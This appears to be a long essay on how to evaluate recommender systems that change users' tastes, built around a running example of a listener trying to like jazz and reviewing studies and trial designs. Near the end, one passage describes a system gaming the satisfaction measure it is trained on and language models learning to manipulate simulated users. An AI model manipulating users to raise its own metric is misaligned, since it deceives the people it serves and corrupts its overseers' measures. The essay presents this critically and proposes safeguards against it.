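Ruth may not want to hear jazz tonight, but she wants to become someone who does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and wishes he didn't. Brown divides authenticity into understanding oneself and "volitional alignment", which means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. One of Brown's examples is a lawyer who went into law to please her parents and would rather be a painter. An evaluator who had only her work history would conclude that she liked the law.

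By this standard, a system does well when it helps a user's immediate desires match the ones she endorses. But it could also do well by changing which desires she endorses. If Ruth wants to enjoy jazz, an assistant might help her enjoy it, or it might persuade her that she never needed to. Kanwal and Tran's limit on conflict between short-term wants and long-term values has the same weakness, because a system can reduce the conflict by changing either one.

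Second-order desires can also come from other people. If Ruth wants to like jazz only because her new friends look down on rock, her love of rock may be more her own than her wish to like jazz.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a recommender around a related conflict. Some economists model it as a struggle between two selves, one far-sighted and one after instant gratification. Anwar and colleagues don't commit themselves to that picture. They give each item two scores for each user: enrichment, which is the value the user gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

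choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight Ruth gives to enrichment, and her options include anything she could do away from the service. Suppose her λ is 0.4 and her scores out of ten are as follows.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz record | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Rock playlist | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Looking out of a train window | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
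| Game on her phone | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the service offers both kinds of music, she picks rock and gets 5 points of enrichment. If it offers only jazz and her alternative is looking out the window, she picks jazz and gets 8. But if she has the game on her phone and the service offers only jazz, she plays the game and gets 1, so the service should then offer rock. Similarly, one of the three researchers received *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later, but finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

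Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows all the scores and the probability of each outside option, its best strategy is to recommend whatever gives the most expected enrichment in the current round. To estimate the scores, they assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. With a weight of 0.8, Ruth would rate the jazz record at 6.8 and the rock playlist at 5.4, although she chooses rock when offered both. In simulations and tests on MovieLens data, their method beat systems that ignored temptation.

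The model can help Ruth follow a preference she already has. It doesn't cover a preference she is trying to acquire, because it replaces one fixed preference with two, and the enrichment scores are still fixed. If hearing an easy record made the next one more rewarding, the best choice for today might no longer be the best over a year.

### What the user would want if informed

Some preferences rest on mistakes. Ruth might avoid jazz because she believes the musicians play notes at random. If she learned that many jazz solos follow a repeating sequence of chords, she might want to hear more. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier work, correcting students' inaccurate beliefs changed the students' educational preferences. A standard based on informed preferences would credit a system for changes caused by better information, but not for changes that depend on a falsehood.

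Brown gives a fictional example of how a recommender could mislead someone without telling her anything false. Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to resist their influence. In fact, the system chose the content because of where she lives. If the system had explained this, she might have made a different decision.

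Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. People also change through drift or by deliberate choice, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better. Ruth the rock fan and Ruth the jazz fan might agree on every fact and still like different music. If Paul is right, some of the relevant information comes only with the experience. An evaluator must also guess what a better-informed Ruth would want, and could easily substitute their own taste for hers.

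### How the change came about

Another approach is to examine how the system changed the user's preference. Suppose two services each lead Ruth to like jazz. One labels its jazz suggestions, explains why it made them and lets her turn them off. The other hides jazz in playlists it describes as rock. Only the first would get credit for the change, even if she were equally pleased with both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good process more fully in their account of the ideal assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know a person's values for certain. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Because this standard treats restricting her values as a fault, it applies to entrenching them as well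 as to changing them in unwanted ways.

*Who's in Charge? (2026)* describes a pattern to look for in conversations with chat assistants. In "value judgment distortion", an assistant changes someone's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. One form occurs when the assistant gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it without thinking it through. The paper's scheme also classifies how the assistant responds, such as by refusing to validate the distortion or by correcting a factual claim. But a reader of the transcript still has to judge which values are authentic.

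Kanwal and Tran propose limits that an evaluator could, in principle, calculate. The system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that feed into a person's preferences, though this doesn't apply to moral disagreements. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve her future options. It should also keep its total influence within a budget:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

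Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences we would expect with the system and those we would expect with some baseline. B is the total budget, and δ is the largest distance allowed at any one step.

The formula is strict because it counts a lasting change again every month. Suppose Ruth's liking for jazz would have stayed at 2 out of 10, but the service raises it to 5 and it remains there. The distance is 3 every month, so a budget of 30 is used up after ten months even though her taste changed only once. As with the earlier definition of influence, the result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. If a tutor would also have brought Ruth to 5, the distance is zero.

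Checks on how a change came about are better for ruling it out than for showing that it was worthwhile. An honest service could introduce Ruth to something that takes up all her evenings and that she later wishes she had never tried. Another could be completely open with her and not help her at all.

### Helping users find out what they want

Not everyone has a goal as clear as Ruth's. *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson, 2016) proposed recommenders that help people develop, explore and understand their own preferences. For example, a system might show people items it predicts they will hate, so they can find out whether the prediction is right. A later research plan, *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, argues that extrapolating from what people have liked may narrow their perspectives and encourage complacency.

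There is still little evidence on whether this works. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) lists self-actualisation among applications it calls largely underexplored. In *Reading News with a Purpose* (2019), Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues ran a small test with 58 people in the United States. Participants chose which of four reading profiles was closest to their interests and saw a map of news topics based on it. They then picked three topics to read about for each of two goals, "Broaden your Horizons" and "Discover the Unexplored".

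The second goal led them to choose less familiar topics. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with familiarity averaging 1.00 against 1.01 on the study's measure. The topics' similarity to the profile's existing interests didn't differ significantly. Sullivan and colleagues measured what people intended to read, not what they read, and the profiles belonged to other people. The experiment suggests that a stated goal can change intentions slightly, but gives no evidence that anyone developed a new interest.

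### The case for leaving people as they are

A critic might say that none of this is the service's business, since Ruth pays for music and no one asked its designers to improve her. Another subscriber may have tried jazz for years and settled on rock after careful thought. Playing him what he chooses respects his autonomy. A system that earned points for changing him would treat his taste as a defect.

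In the debate that Lyngs and colleagues stage, a libertarian executive finds it patronising for well-educated technologists to decide what other people should want, and adds that people sometimes just want to indulge themselves. Some of the public share this concern. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias.

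*Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) proposes that designers build recommenders to steer people towards "life optima". This is an example of what the critic worries about, since a subscriber could reasonably ask who decided what her optima were.

The same paper replies that recommenders already influence moral development, whether or not anyone designed them to, because they influence people's choices. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that no system that structures interaction is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter and more predictable. A service that plays Ruth rock every day because she played it the day before is also influencing her.

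Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that choosing to measure sales or clicks is already a judgement about what makes a recommendation good.

This reply shows that a service can't avoid influencing people, but not that designers may choose the direction of that influence. The objection remains strong against standards that let someone else decide what the user should want, such as an expert's list of worthwhile music, but it is much weaker against helping Ruth with jazz, because she asked for that help. Her remark on the settings page is as much a present choice as her latest click, so respecting present choices is no reason to count only the click.

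The evaluator has no good reason to reward the service for changing the subscriber who knows jazz and has asked for nothing. They can score it on how much he enjoys his music, and check that it isn't deceiving him or hiding alternatives. The same system may therefore deserve credit for changing Ruth and for leaving him as he is.

Lyngs and colleagues suggest letting users choose how a system infers what they want. They cite research showing that people's support for nudges depends on whether they agree with the nudges' aims. But answering takes effort, and most of the MovieLens prompts in *You Know What You Will Like* went unanswered. Designers would still have to choose a default for users who don't reply.

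### What an evaluator could observe

Most of these standards require asking users questions, and an evaluator can combine the answers with records of what the system did. Varshney suggests measuring autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire about whether people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist outside control. The index measures a personal trait, so Varshney proposes averaging scores over many users to assess a system. It may be too general to detect the effect of one music service.

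| Standard | Something to observe | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated in advance | Progress towards a goal the user wrote down, with any revisions she makes | She may not have known what she was asking for |
| Approval afterwards | Whether she is glad of the change once she has seen how it happened and what the alternatives were | The system may have produced the approval, or she may have adapted to having little choice |
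| Approval at both times | The share of users who wanted the change before and are glad of it after | It misses welcome surprises, and influence may predate the first answer |
| Second-order desires | The gap between what she chooses and what she says she wants to want | The gap also closes if she gives up the wish |
| Informed preferences | Whether her choice changes after she gets accurate information about the options and why she saw them | Some things can't be learned without the experience, and the evaluator chooses what to tell her |
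| Quality of the process | False claims, hidden alternatives and pressure in records of what the system showed or said; average scores on the autonomy index | An honest process can still lead to a change she regrets |

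## Measuring a system's effect on users over time

An evaluator who has chosen a standard for judging changes in Ruth still has to find out whether the service meets it. Some of that work comes before anyone uses the new system. In order, the evaluator should:

1. Record each user's goals and preferences before the system can affect them.
2. Report offline scores separately for users who changed and users who didn't.
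3. Estimate before release how the system is likely to change people.
4. Assign users at random, with one group that never gets the system.
5. Measure behaviour and approval on several dates.
6. Withdraw the system and keep measuring.

*Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* calls for long-term evaluation with real people, because higher offline accuracy doesn't reliably bring more value to users or businesses. Such studies are still rare, and none of the studies below takes all six steps.

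### Recording goals and splitting the offline score

The first record should cover what Ruth plays, what she says she likes, and what, if anything, she would like to change. The evaluator should date it and keep it unaltered, since the service may influence her later answers. Any goal has to be specific enough to check, such as "choose jazz for myself most weeks and enjoy it" rather than "get into jazz." If Ruth later revises the goal, the evaluator should keep both versions.

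The second step needs only the existing log. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users kept the same tastes over the period and the other 100 changed. The invented scores below show the share of recommended tracks that match a hidden play.

| | Unchanged users (900) | Changed users (100) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.280 |
| System B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.274 |

A does better on the pooled score, although B does more than twice as well for the people who changed. A developer who saw only the last column would not see this.

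The evaluator should use separate sets of plays to decide which users changed and to score the systems, for example by grouping users on odd weeks and scoring on even ones. Otherwise, a few unusual plays could put a user in the "changed" group and also make every system look bad at predicting her. Even with separate plays, this method measures only how well A and B track change, not how they would change users, because all these users changed while an earlier system was running.

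### Predicting how a system would shift its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate such changes before release. They first train a neural network on records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from her history. An assumed formula then turns those preferences into the probability that she will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

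The evaluator then gives the network Ruth's history and lets the candidate system pick her next list. The network simulates her choice, adds it to the history and estimates her preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for Ruth under a system she has never used.

The next task is to decide which futures need a closer look. Carroll and colleagues compare each one with a "safe" course of preferences, meaning one the designers trust not to be especially harmful:

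D = Σ E[ value of the chosen item given her preferences with the system − value of the same item given her safe preferences ]

The sum runs over time steps, and E is the average over possible futures. A large D means the system's choices look good mainly when judged by preferences the system has produced in the user.

They try two definitions of a safe course for a user's preferences. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, called natural preference shifts, her preferences change as they would with a recommender that shows items at random. The two definitions can give different results, as these invented cases for Ruth show.

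| | Entrenched in rock | Helped into jazz |
|---|---|---|
| What she plays | 10 rock tracks | 10 jazz tracks |
| Her liking for that genre, with the system | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Her initial liking for it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Her liking for it with random recommendations | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D from initial preferences | 0 | 6 |
| D from natural shifts | 4 | 6 |

The entrenching system looks perfectly safe when measured against Ruth's initial preferences. This baseline is another form of the fixed-preference assumption, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to stay close to it would try to keep users static. The natural baseline detects the entrenchment. But both baselines flag the help with jazz that Ruth asked for, because her preferences wouldn't have changed that way without it. The evaluator should treat a high D as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. They could also add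 the course of change Ruth asked for to the list of safe ones, because the method lets designers choose what goes on it.

Another weakness of D as a warning sign is that, as a difference, it can be negative. If a service played Ruth so much rock that she grew sick of it, the tracks would be worth less to her than if she had never used the service, and D would fall. The evaluator would have to notice this from her declining enjoyment instead.

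Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They trained some systems only to maximise engagement and others to also do well by the two safe baselines. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| System | Preferences the system produced | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
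| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the safe baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead for engagement alone would win an ordinary comparison. It had shifted users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable, and users would not have valued those choices under either their original tastes or the tastes they would have developed without the system. Including these two baselines in the objective reduced engagement by about 30%.

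These results used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change. A real service would have to rely on the trained network, which overestimated the worst system's score. When the researchers trained systems inside the network's own simulation, the system that ignored the baselines had a true combined score of 3.36, but the network estimated 7.17. The system that included them had a true score of 15.52 and an estimated score of 15.15. The network ranked the two systems correctly, so the method could help choose between candidates, but its estimates of harm could be far too low.

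The simulation was also designed so that changing users' preferences would bring better results, and real preferences may change in more complicated ways. The network can learn about the effects of jazz only if some past users heard a lot of it. Its predictions are therefore more useful for choosing what to test on people than as a substitute for testing.

### Checking what a user could come to be recommended

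A simpler check is whether Ruth could get jazz recommendations at all by changing what she does. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would lead the system to recommend it. The researchers consider two kinds of change: editing old ratings and rating a new batch of recommendations. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items she can reach, and the system's availability is the share of items that at least one user can reach. The researchers also measure the difficulty of reaching an item by how far the user's ratings would have to move from her existing or predicted ones.

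A recommender may be unable to recommend some items, whatever a user does. Many recommenders describe each user and each item by a list of numbers, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a system uses two numbers, for rock and jazz, and describes a rock record as (1, 0), a jazz record as (0, 1) and a fusion record as (0.4, 0.4). If Ruth's numbers are r for rock and j for jazz, neither below zero, the records score r, j and 0.4 × (r + j). The fusion score is never more than 0.8 times the larger of r and j. As long as Ruth hasn't heard the other two records, a system that recommends one record at a time will never choose the fusion record, even if she likes both genres equally.

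Dean and colleagues tested models trained on about ten million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per film, and for users who had seen fewer than 100 films, they could confirm availability for only about 60% of films. With 256 or 512 numbers, they could confirm it for about 99%. The true figures could be higher, because they tested only one possible taste per film. Films that failed the test tended to be less popular, so the system might not collect the ratings that would make them available later.

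Larger models gave simulated users less recourse than smaller ones when the users could only rate five new films and couldn't edit their history. Users with longer histories also tended to have slightly less recourse, and rating five random films gave users slightly more than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. Ruth has years of rock in her history and mostly rates what the service offers, so letting her edit or delete old entries could help her more than a more accurate model would.

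Reachability doesn't depend on predicting what Ruth will do, so a system can't pass by assuming that she will stay the same. But reaching a record may be impractical. If Ruth has to give one star to fifty rock albums she loves before any jazz appears, she probably won't do it, so the evaluator should report difficulty as well as recourse. A reachable record may also be a poor introduction to jazz. The published tests cover only a single round of recommendations from one family of models.

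### Running a trial with a group that never gets the system

A trial comparing recommender A with recommender B would show which changes people more, but not how either compares with no recommendations. If 10% of A's users take up a new genre and 25% of B's do, A might be keeping people from new genres, B might be pushing people toward them, or both. A third group that gets no recommendations helps to separate these possibilities.

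Long-running control groups exist, but they usually measure the effect of updates to a system rather than the effect of the system itself. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes tests in which Netflix periodically withholds improvements to its personalisation from a small fraction of members. Comparing these members with the rest shows the effect of a period of updates, but not how people would have developed without a recommender, because both groups still have one.

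The evaluator has to decide what "no system" means before the trial begins. One reasonable choice would be a search box and a list of new releases that is the same for everyone. A random playlist would be closer to the natural baseline above, but few subscribers would put up with it for long. Two different control groups are worth running where possible, because a conclusion that holds against both doesn't depend on the choice between them.

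Each system should also learn only from its own group. If one model learns from everyone, the jazz that B's users play can change what A recommends. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, when they tested whether showing new and little-known videos on a large short-video platform helped those videos find an audience. In an ordinary experiment, both groups share the same videos, so any success spreads to the control group. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, and let each group see only its own share.

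The trial has to last long enough for tastes to change. In the survey behind HorizonBench, few preferences changed much in two weeks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, 2025) reports a test of more than a month in a Norwegian newspaper's app, at least as long as earlier tests of news recommenders. Personalisation increased engagement, but the paper says that measuring its effect on cancellations would need a much longer period. Ruth's service should plan for a trial of at least several months, and measure her before it starts, early on, near the end and afterwards.

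On each date, the evaluator should count separately what Ruth finds for herself and what the service recommends, because her own choices are better evidence of her taste. The evaluator should ask about approval on the same dates, using the standards from the previous section.

### Following up after the system is gone

Withdrawing a system helps to show whether a user's preferences have changed or whether their new choices depend on the recommendations. If Ruth still chooses jazz two months after B is withdrawn, she has probably acquired a taste for it. If she goes straight back to rock, B was supplying jazz without changing her taste much. Withdrawal can also reveal entrenchment. If A's users begin exploring as soon as it is withdrawn, A may have been keeping them from exploring before.

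But a lasting effect can also come from the software. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, making them more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. It assigned users to the campaign at random and stopped boosting the videos for each user once that user had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

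Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. Some viewers turned out to enjoy celebrity videos, which the system had rarely shown them. The system trained on their reactions and kept recommending related videos after the reminders stopped. This explanation doesn't require the viewers to have changed, because they may have liked such videos all along.

Ruth's evaluator could make the same mistake. If B's users return to a normal recommender that has learned from their months with B, it will keep offering them jazz. After withdrawal, everyone should get the same service, with no data from the trial. Otherwise, the evaluator can't attribute a difference between the groups to the listeners themselves.

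### What the long studies found

The study closest to Ruth's situation is *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022). Spotify users chose a genre they were curious about from a list of 13, with the genres furthest from their own taste at the top. In each of four sessions over six weeks, they received a playlist from that genre. From the second session on, they could use a slider to make the playlist closer to their own taste or more typical of the genre. Excluding people who failed an attention check, 338 completed at least the first two sessions and 251 completed all four.

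By the last session, users' most-played tracks had moved 0.034 closer to the chosen genre, on a distance measure based on energy, mood, danceability and how acoustic the music is. The change was statistically significant but small, and Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether the tool caused it. Every participant had the tool, so there was no comparison group without it. They had all picked a genre they were curious about, so some might have explored it anyway.

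Regression to the mean could also explain part of the move. Suppose Ruth's top tracks usually lie 0.50 from jazz, but the distance varies between 0.45 and 0.55 with her mood. If she joins during a heavy rock phase, when it is 0.55, we would expect it to fall to about 0.50 six weeks later even if the system had no effect on her. This could have happened in the study because people mostly chose genres far from their tracks at the start. A control group chosen in the same way would show the same fall, and the evaluator could subtract it.

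The study includes one randomised comparison. Half the users began with a playlist typical of the genre and half with one closer to their own taste. Those who began with the typical playlist moved further towards the genre. This is better evidence that the tool had some effect, though part of the shift may only reflect users playing the tracks they had been asked to play. The first playlist's influence on where people set the slider faded after the second session.

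Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, followed people for longer. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the researchers only observed them. Over the next four, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday. One group's mixes covered 20 genres of electronic music, and the other group's were all trance. After four more weeks without mixes, participants completed a final questionnaire.

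Both groups became more open to the music. The share with an openness score of at least 3 out of 5 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the difference between those increases is only two or three people. The study also had no group without mixes, so the rise in both groups could have come from being paid to think about electronic music for three months.

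The reactions to the mixes are more informative. The trance group tended to give higher ratings, but only weakly. The varied group more often opened a playlist to hear the full tracks, with a median of 15 people per session against 9 in the trance group. Some people opened it even after mixes that most of the group disliked. An evaluator would therefore prefer trance if they judged by ratings, but variety if they wanted to arouse curiosity.

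A larger experiment with 1,064 users of a Brazilian book site shows a similar conflict over a much shorter time. Everyone saw 24 books, half of them from genres they hadn't listed as favourites. For one group, the books from these unfamiliar genres carried labels such as "Recommended by Stephen King". The labels raised the share of unfamiliar genres on reading lists from about 30% to 36%. But people who saw the labels were less satisfied with their choices and less inclined to read the books or use the app again. They also rated the recommendations as slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. All the differences in ratings were below 5%.

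The experiment ended with the reading lists, so we don't know whether anyone read the books or came to like a new genre. One type of label also showed an invented number of people who had picked the book that day. A standard based on how a change came about would give no credit for choices that resulted from that number.

There may be better ways to introduce people to unfamiliar things. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) tested immersive and informative introductions to songs outside people's usual tastes. Being absorbed in a story best predicted interest in a song. Learning something new about the artist or the music's social background had a weaker effect but was easier to achieve. Ruth's service could try both, but interest in one song is only a first step towards liking jazz.

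### Live experiments on exploration

Large platforms have more evidence about another kind of exploration, in which the system tries out items it knows little about. This often lowers engagement at first, so it tends to do badly in short tests. Su and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether it had benefits later.

In the first, they reserved some places for new and little-known videos. The number of videos that then got more than 100 positive reactions within a week, without further help, rose by 119%. Over three months, the number passing much higher thresholds rose by about 50%.

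The second experiment tested whether viewers benefit from having more such videos. For four weeks, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers conclude that exploration serves users in the long run by increasing the number of videos that can find an audience. However, this conclusion depends on combining two separate results, and hiding videos at random may not be the exact reverse of discovering good ones.

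In the third, a ranking system that favoured uncertain items ran for six weeks. The number of satisfied users rose, and people reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a similar effort, which explored a large stock of recent videos and reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%.

These results weaken the assumption that exploration must leave users much worse off. They provide less evidence about whether it changes anyone's taste. "Satisfied" here means that a model predicted a good answer to a satisfaction survey, and people who reacted to more topics may have found things they already liked. To test whether exploration changed Ruth's taste, an experiment would have to measure it before and after.

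### How the choice of measure changes the decision

A hypothetical trial shows how these measures can lead to different decisions. Ruth's service randomly assigns 3,000 subscribers to system A, system B or no recommendations. In each group of 1,000, 200 people have set a goal of getting into a new genre. After six months, the service gives everyone the same plain search page for two months. People count as reaching their goal if, at the end of those two months, they regularly choose the new genre for themselves and are glad of it.

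| | A | B | No recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended tracks played | 30% | 27% | – |
| People with a goal who were satisfied in week 2 (of 200) | 150 | 130 | 120 |
| People with a goal who reached it (of 200) | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| People without a goal who regret a change in their listening (of 800) | 16 | 56 | 16 |

A developer who judges the systems by plays, or who stops the trial after two weeks, would release A. But B is clearly better at helping people reach the goals they set for themselves. With B, 25% of people reached their goal, compared with 10% with A, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 22 percentage points.

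The third group, which got no recommendations, makes it possible to estimate the effects of A and B separately. B did 10 points better than this group, with an interval from about 2 to 18, so it seems to have helped people change. A did 5 points worse, as we would expect if it entrenched them, but the interval runs from about −11 to +1, so A may have had no effect. The service would need a larger trial before saying that A keeps people the same.

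The last row complicates the case for B, because B brought 30 more people to their goals than A did but left 40 more with a change they regret. If the service has to give everyone the same system, B is better only if one regret counts for less than three quarters of a goal reached, and no trial can settle how to weigh the two. In this case the service can avoid the problem by giving B to people with a goal and A to everyone else. It should then expect about 50 goals reached and 16 regrets per 1,000 people, if subscribers still state their goals honestly once their answers affect which system they get.

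### What can go wrong in such a trial

The people who leave may be the ones the system served worst. Suppose 40 of B's 200 goal-setters cancelled before the end, and 10 of A's. The table counts them as not having reached their goal. If the evaluator left them out, B's success rate would rise from 25% to 31% because users had quit. It is safer to calculate both extremes. B's true rate lies between 25% (none of the 40 succeeded) and 45% (all did), and A's between 10% and 15%, so B is ahead either way.

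Real studies lose people at similar rates. About a quarter of the 338 people in Liang and Willemsen's study didn't complete all four sessions, partly because the researchers didn't invite back some who had spent very little time with the tool. If the 251 who finished moved by 0.034 and the others didn't move at all, the average over all 338 would be 0.025. Porcaro and colleagues deliberately formed two groups with similar attitudes to electronic music, but more people in one group than in the other never responded, and the groups they analysed differed from the start.

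Novelty can make a system look better or worse than it is. People may try B's jazz because it is new, or dislike B because it isn't what they are used to. In Liang and Willemsen's study, 86% of users played the first playlist more than once, but only 55% replayed the third. An evaluator who stopped after the first week would have overestimated later use of the tool. Plotting each measure over time shows whether an early difference is growing or fading.

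Asking people about a preference can help create it. Once Ruth has written down that she wants to like jazz, she may pay more attention to jazz or feel that she should live up to what she wrote. Random assignment solves part of this problem, since the question affects all the groups. But B may work only for people who have just been asked, in which case it would not work if a service released it without the question. Psychologists check for this with a design named after Richard Solomon, in which only half of each group answers the opening questions. If B changes what people play by the same amount in both halves, the questions probably made little difference to B's effect. The evaluator can't compare progress towards a stated goal in this way, because half the people never stated one.

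The most serious problem arises when developers train a system on the evaluator's own measure. Suppose the service asks each month, "Are you glad of how your listening has changed?" and trains B to raise the answers. B could do so by helping people, but it could also play their favourite songs just before the question or, if it can talk to them, persuade them to settle for an easier goal. In experiments by Williams and Carroll, simulated users rewarded language models for this kind of manipulation. The measure would then keep rising but no longer indicate whether people were better off.

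The evaluator should therefore keep some questions and some users out of training, and have someone other than the product team or the assistant ask those questions. Ruth's original goal, recorded before B could influence it, is harder to tamper with than her latest one. Her unaided choices after withdrawal are a further check. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system with the highest engagement did worst by both safe baselines. In a real trial, a similar gap between the measure the system was trained on and the other measures would be a warning sign.

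All of these methods can fail when a system changes people thoroughly. If a service turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, they may still seek out conspiracy content, and be glad of it, long after the service is gone. Detecting this kind of change requires a record of what the system showed or told them and a comparison with people who never used it.

### When a plain offline score is enough

Most evaluations don't need an eight-month trial. An offline score is enough when the no-change, no-influence and right-standard claims are all reasonable for the decision at hand. All three are reasonable for a shop that recommends ink for a customer's printer, and for a test of whether a chat assistant gets arithmetic right.

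Offline scores are also good for finding faults. If a software update halves nDCG on the same data, something has probably broken, and the developers should find out what before they study the update's long-term effect on users. Offline scores also work for choosing between two versions that recommend almost the same tracks, because the two can't affect Ruth very differently.

A long trial is most justified when a system will choose much of what people see for months, when the candidate systems differ in how much unfamiliar material they offer, or when users have asked for help to change. Ruth's service meets all three conditions. A researcher with no live users can still split the offline score and check reachability, but should claim only that a system predicts past choices well, not that it is better for the people who made them.
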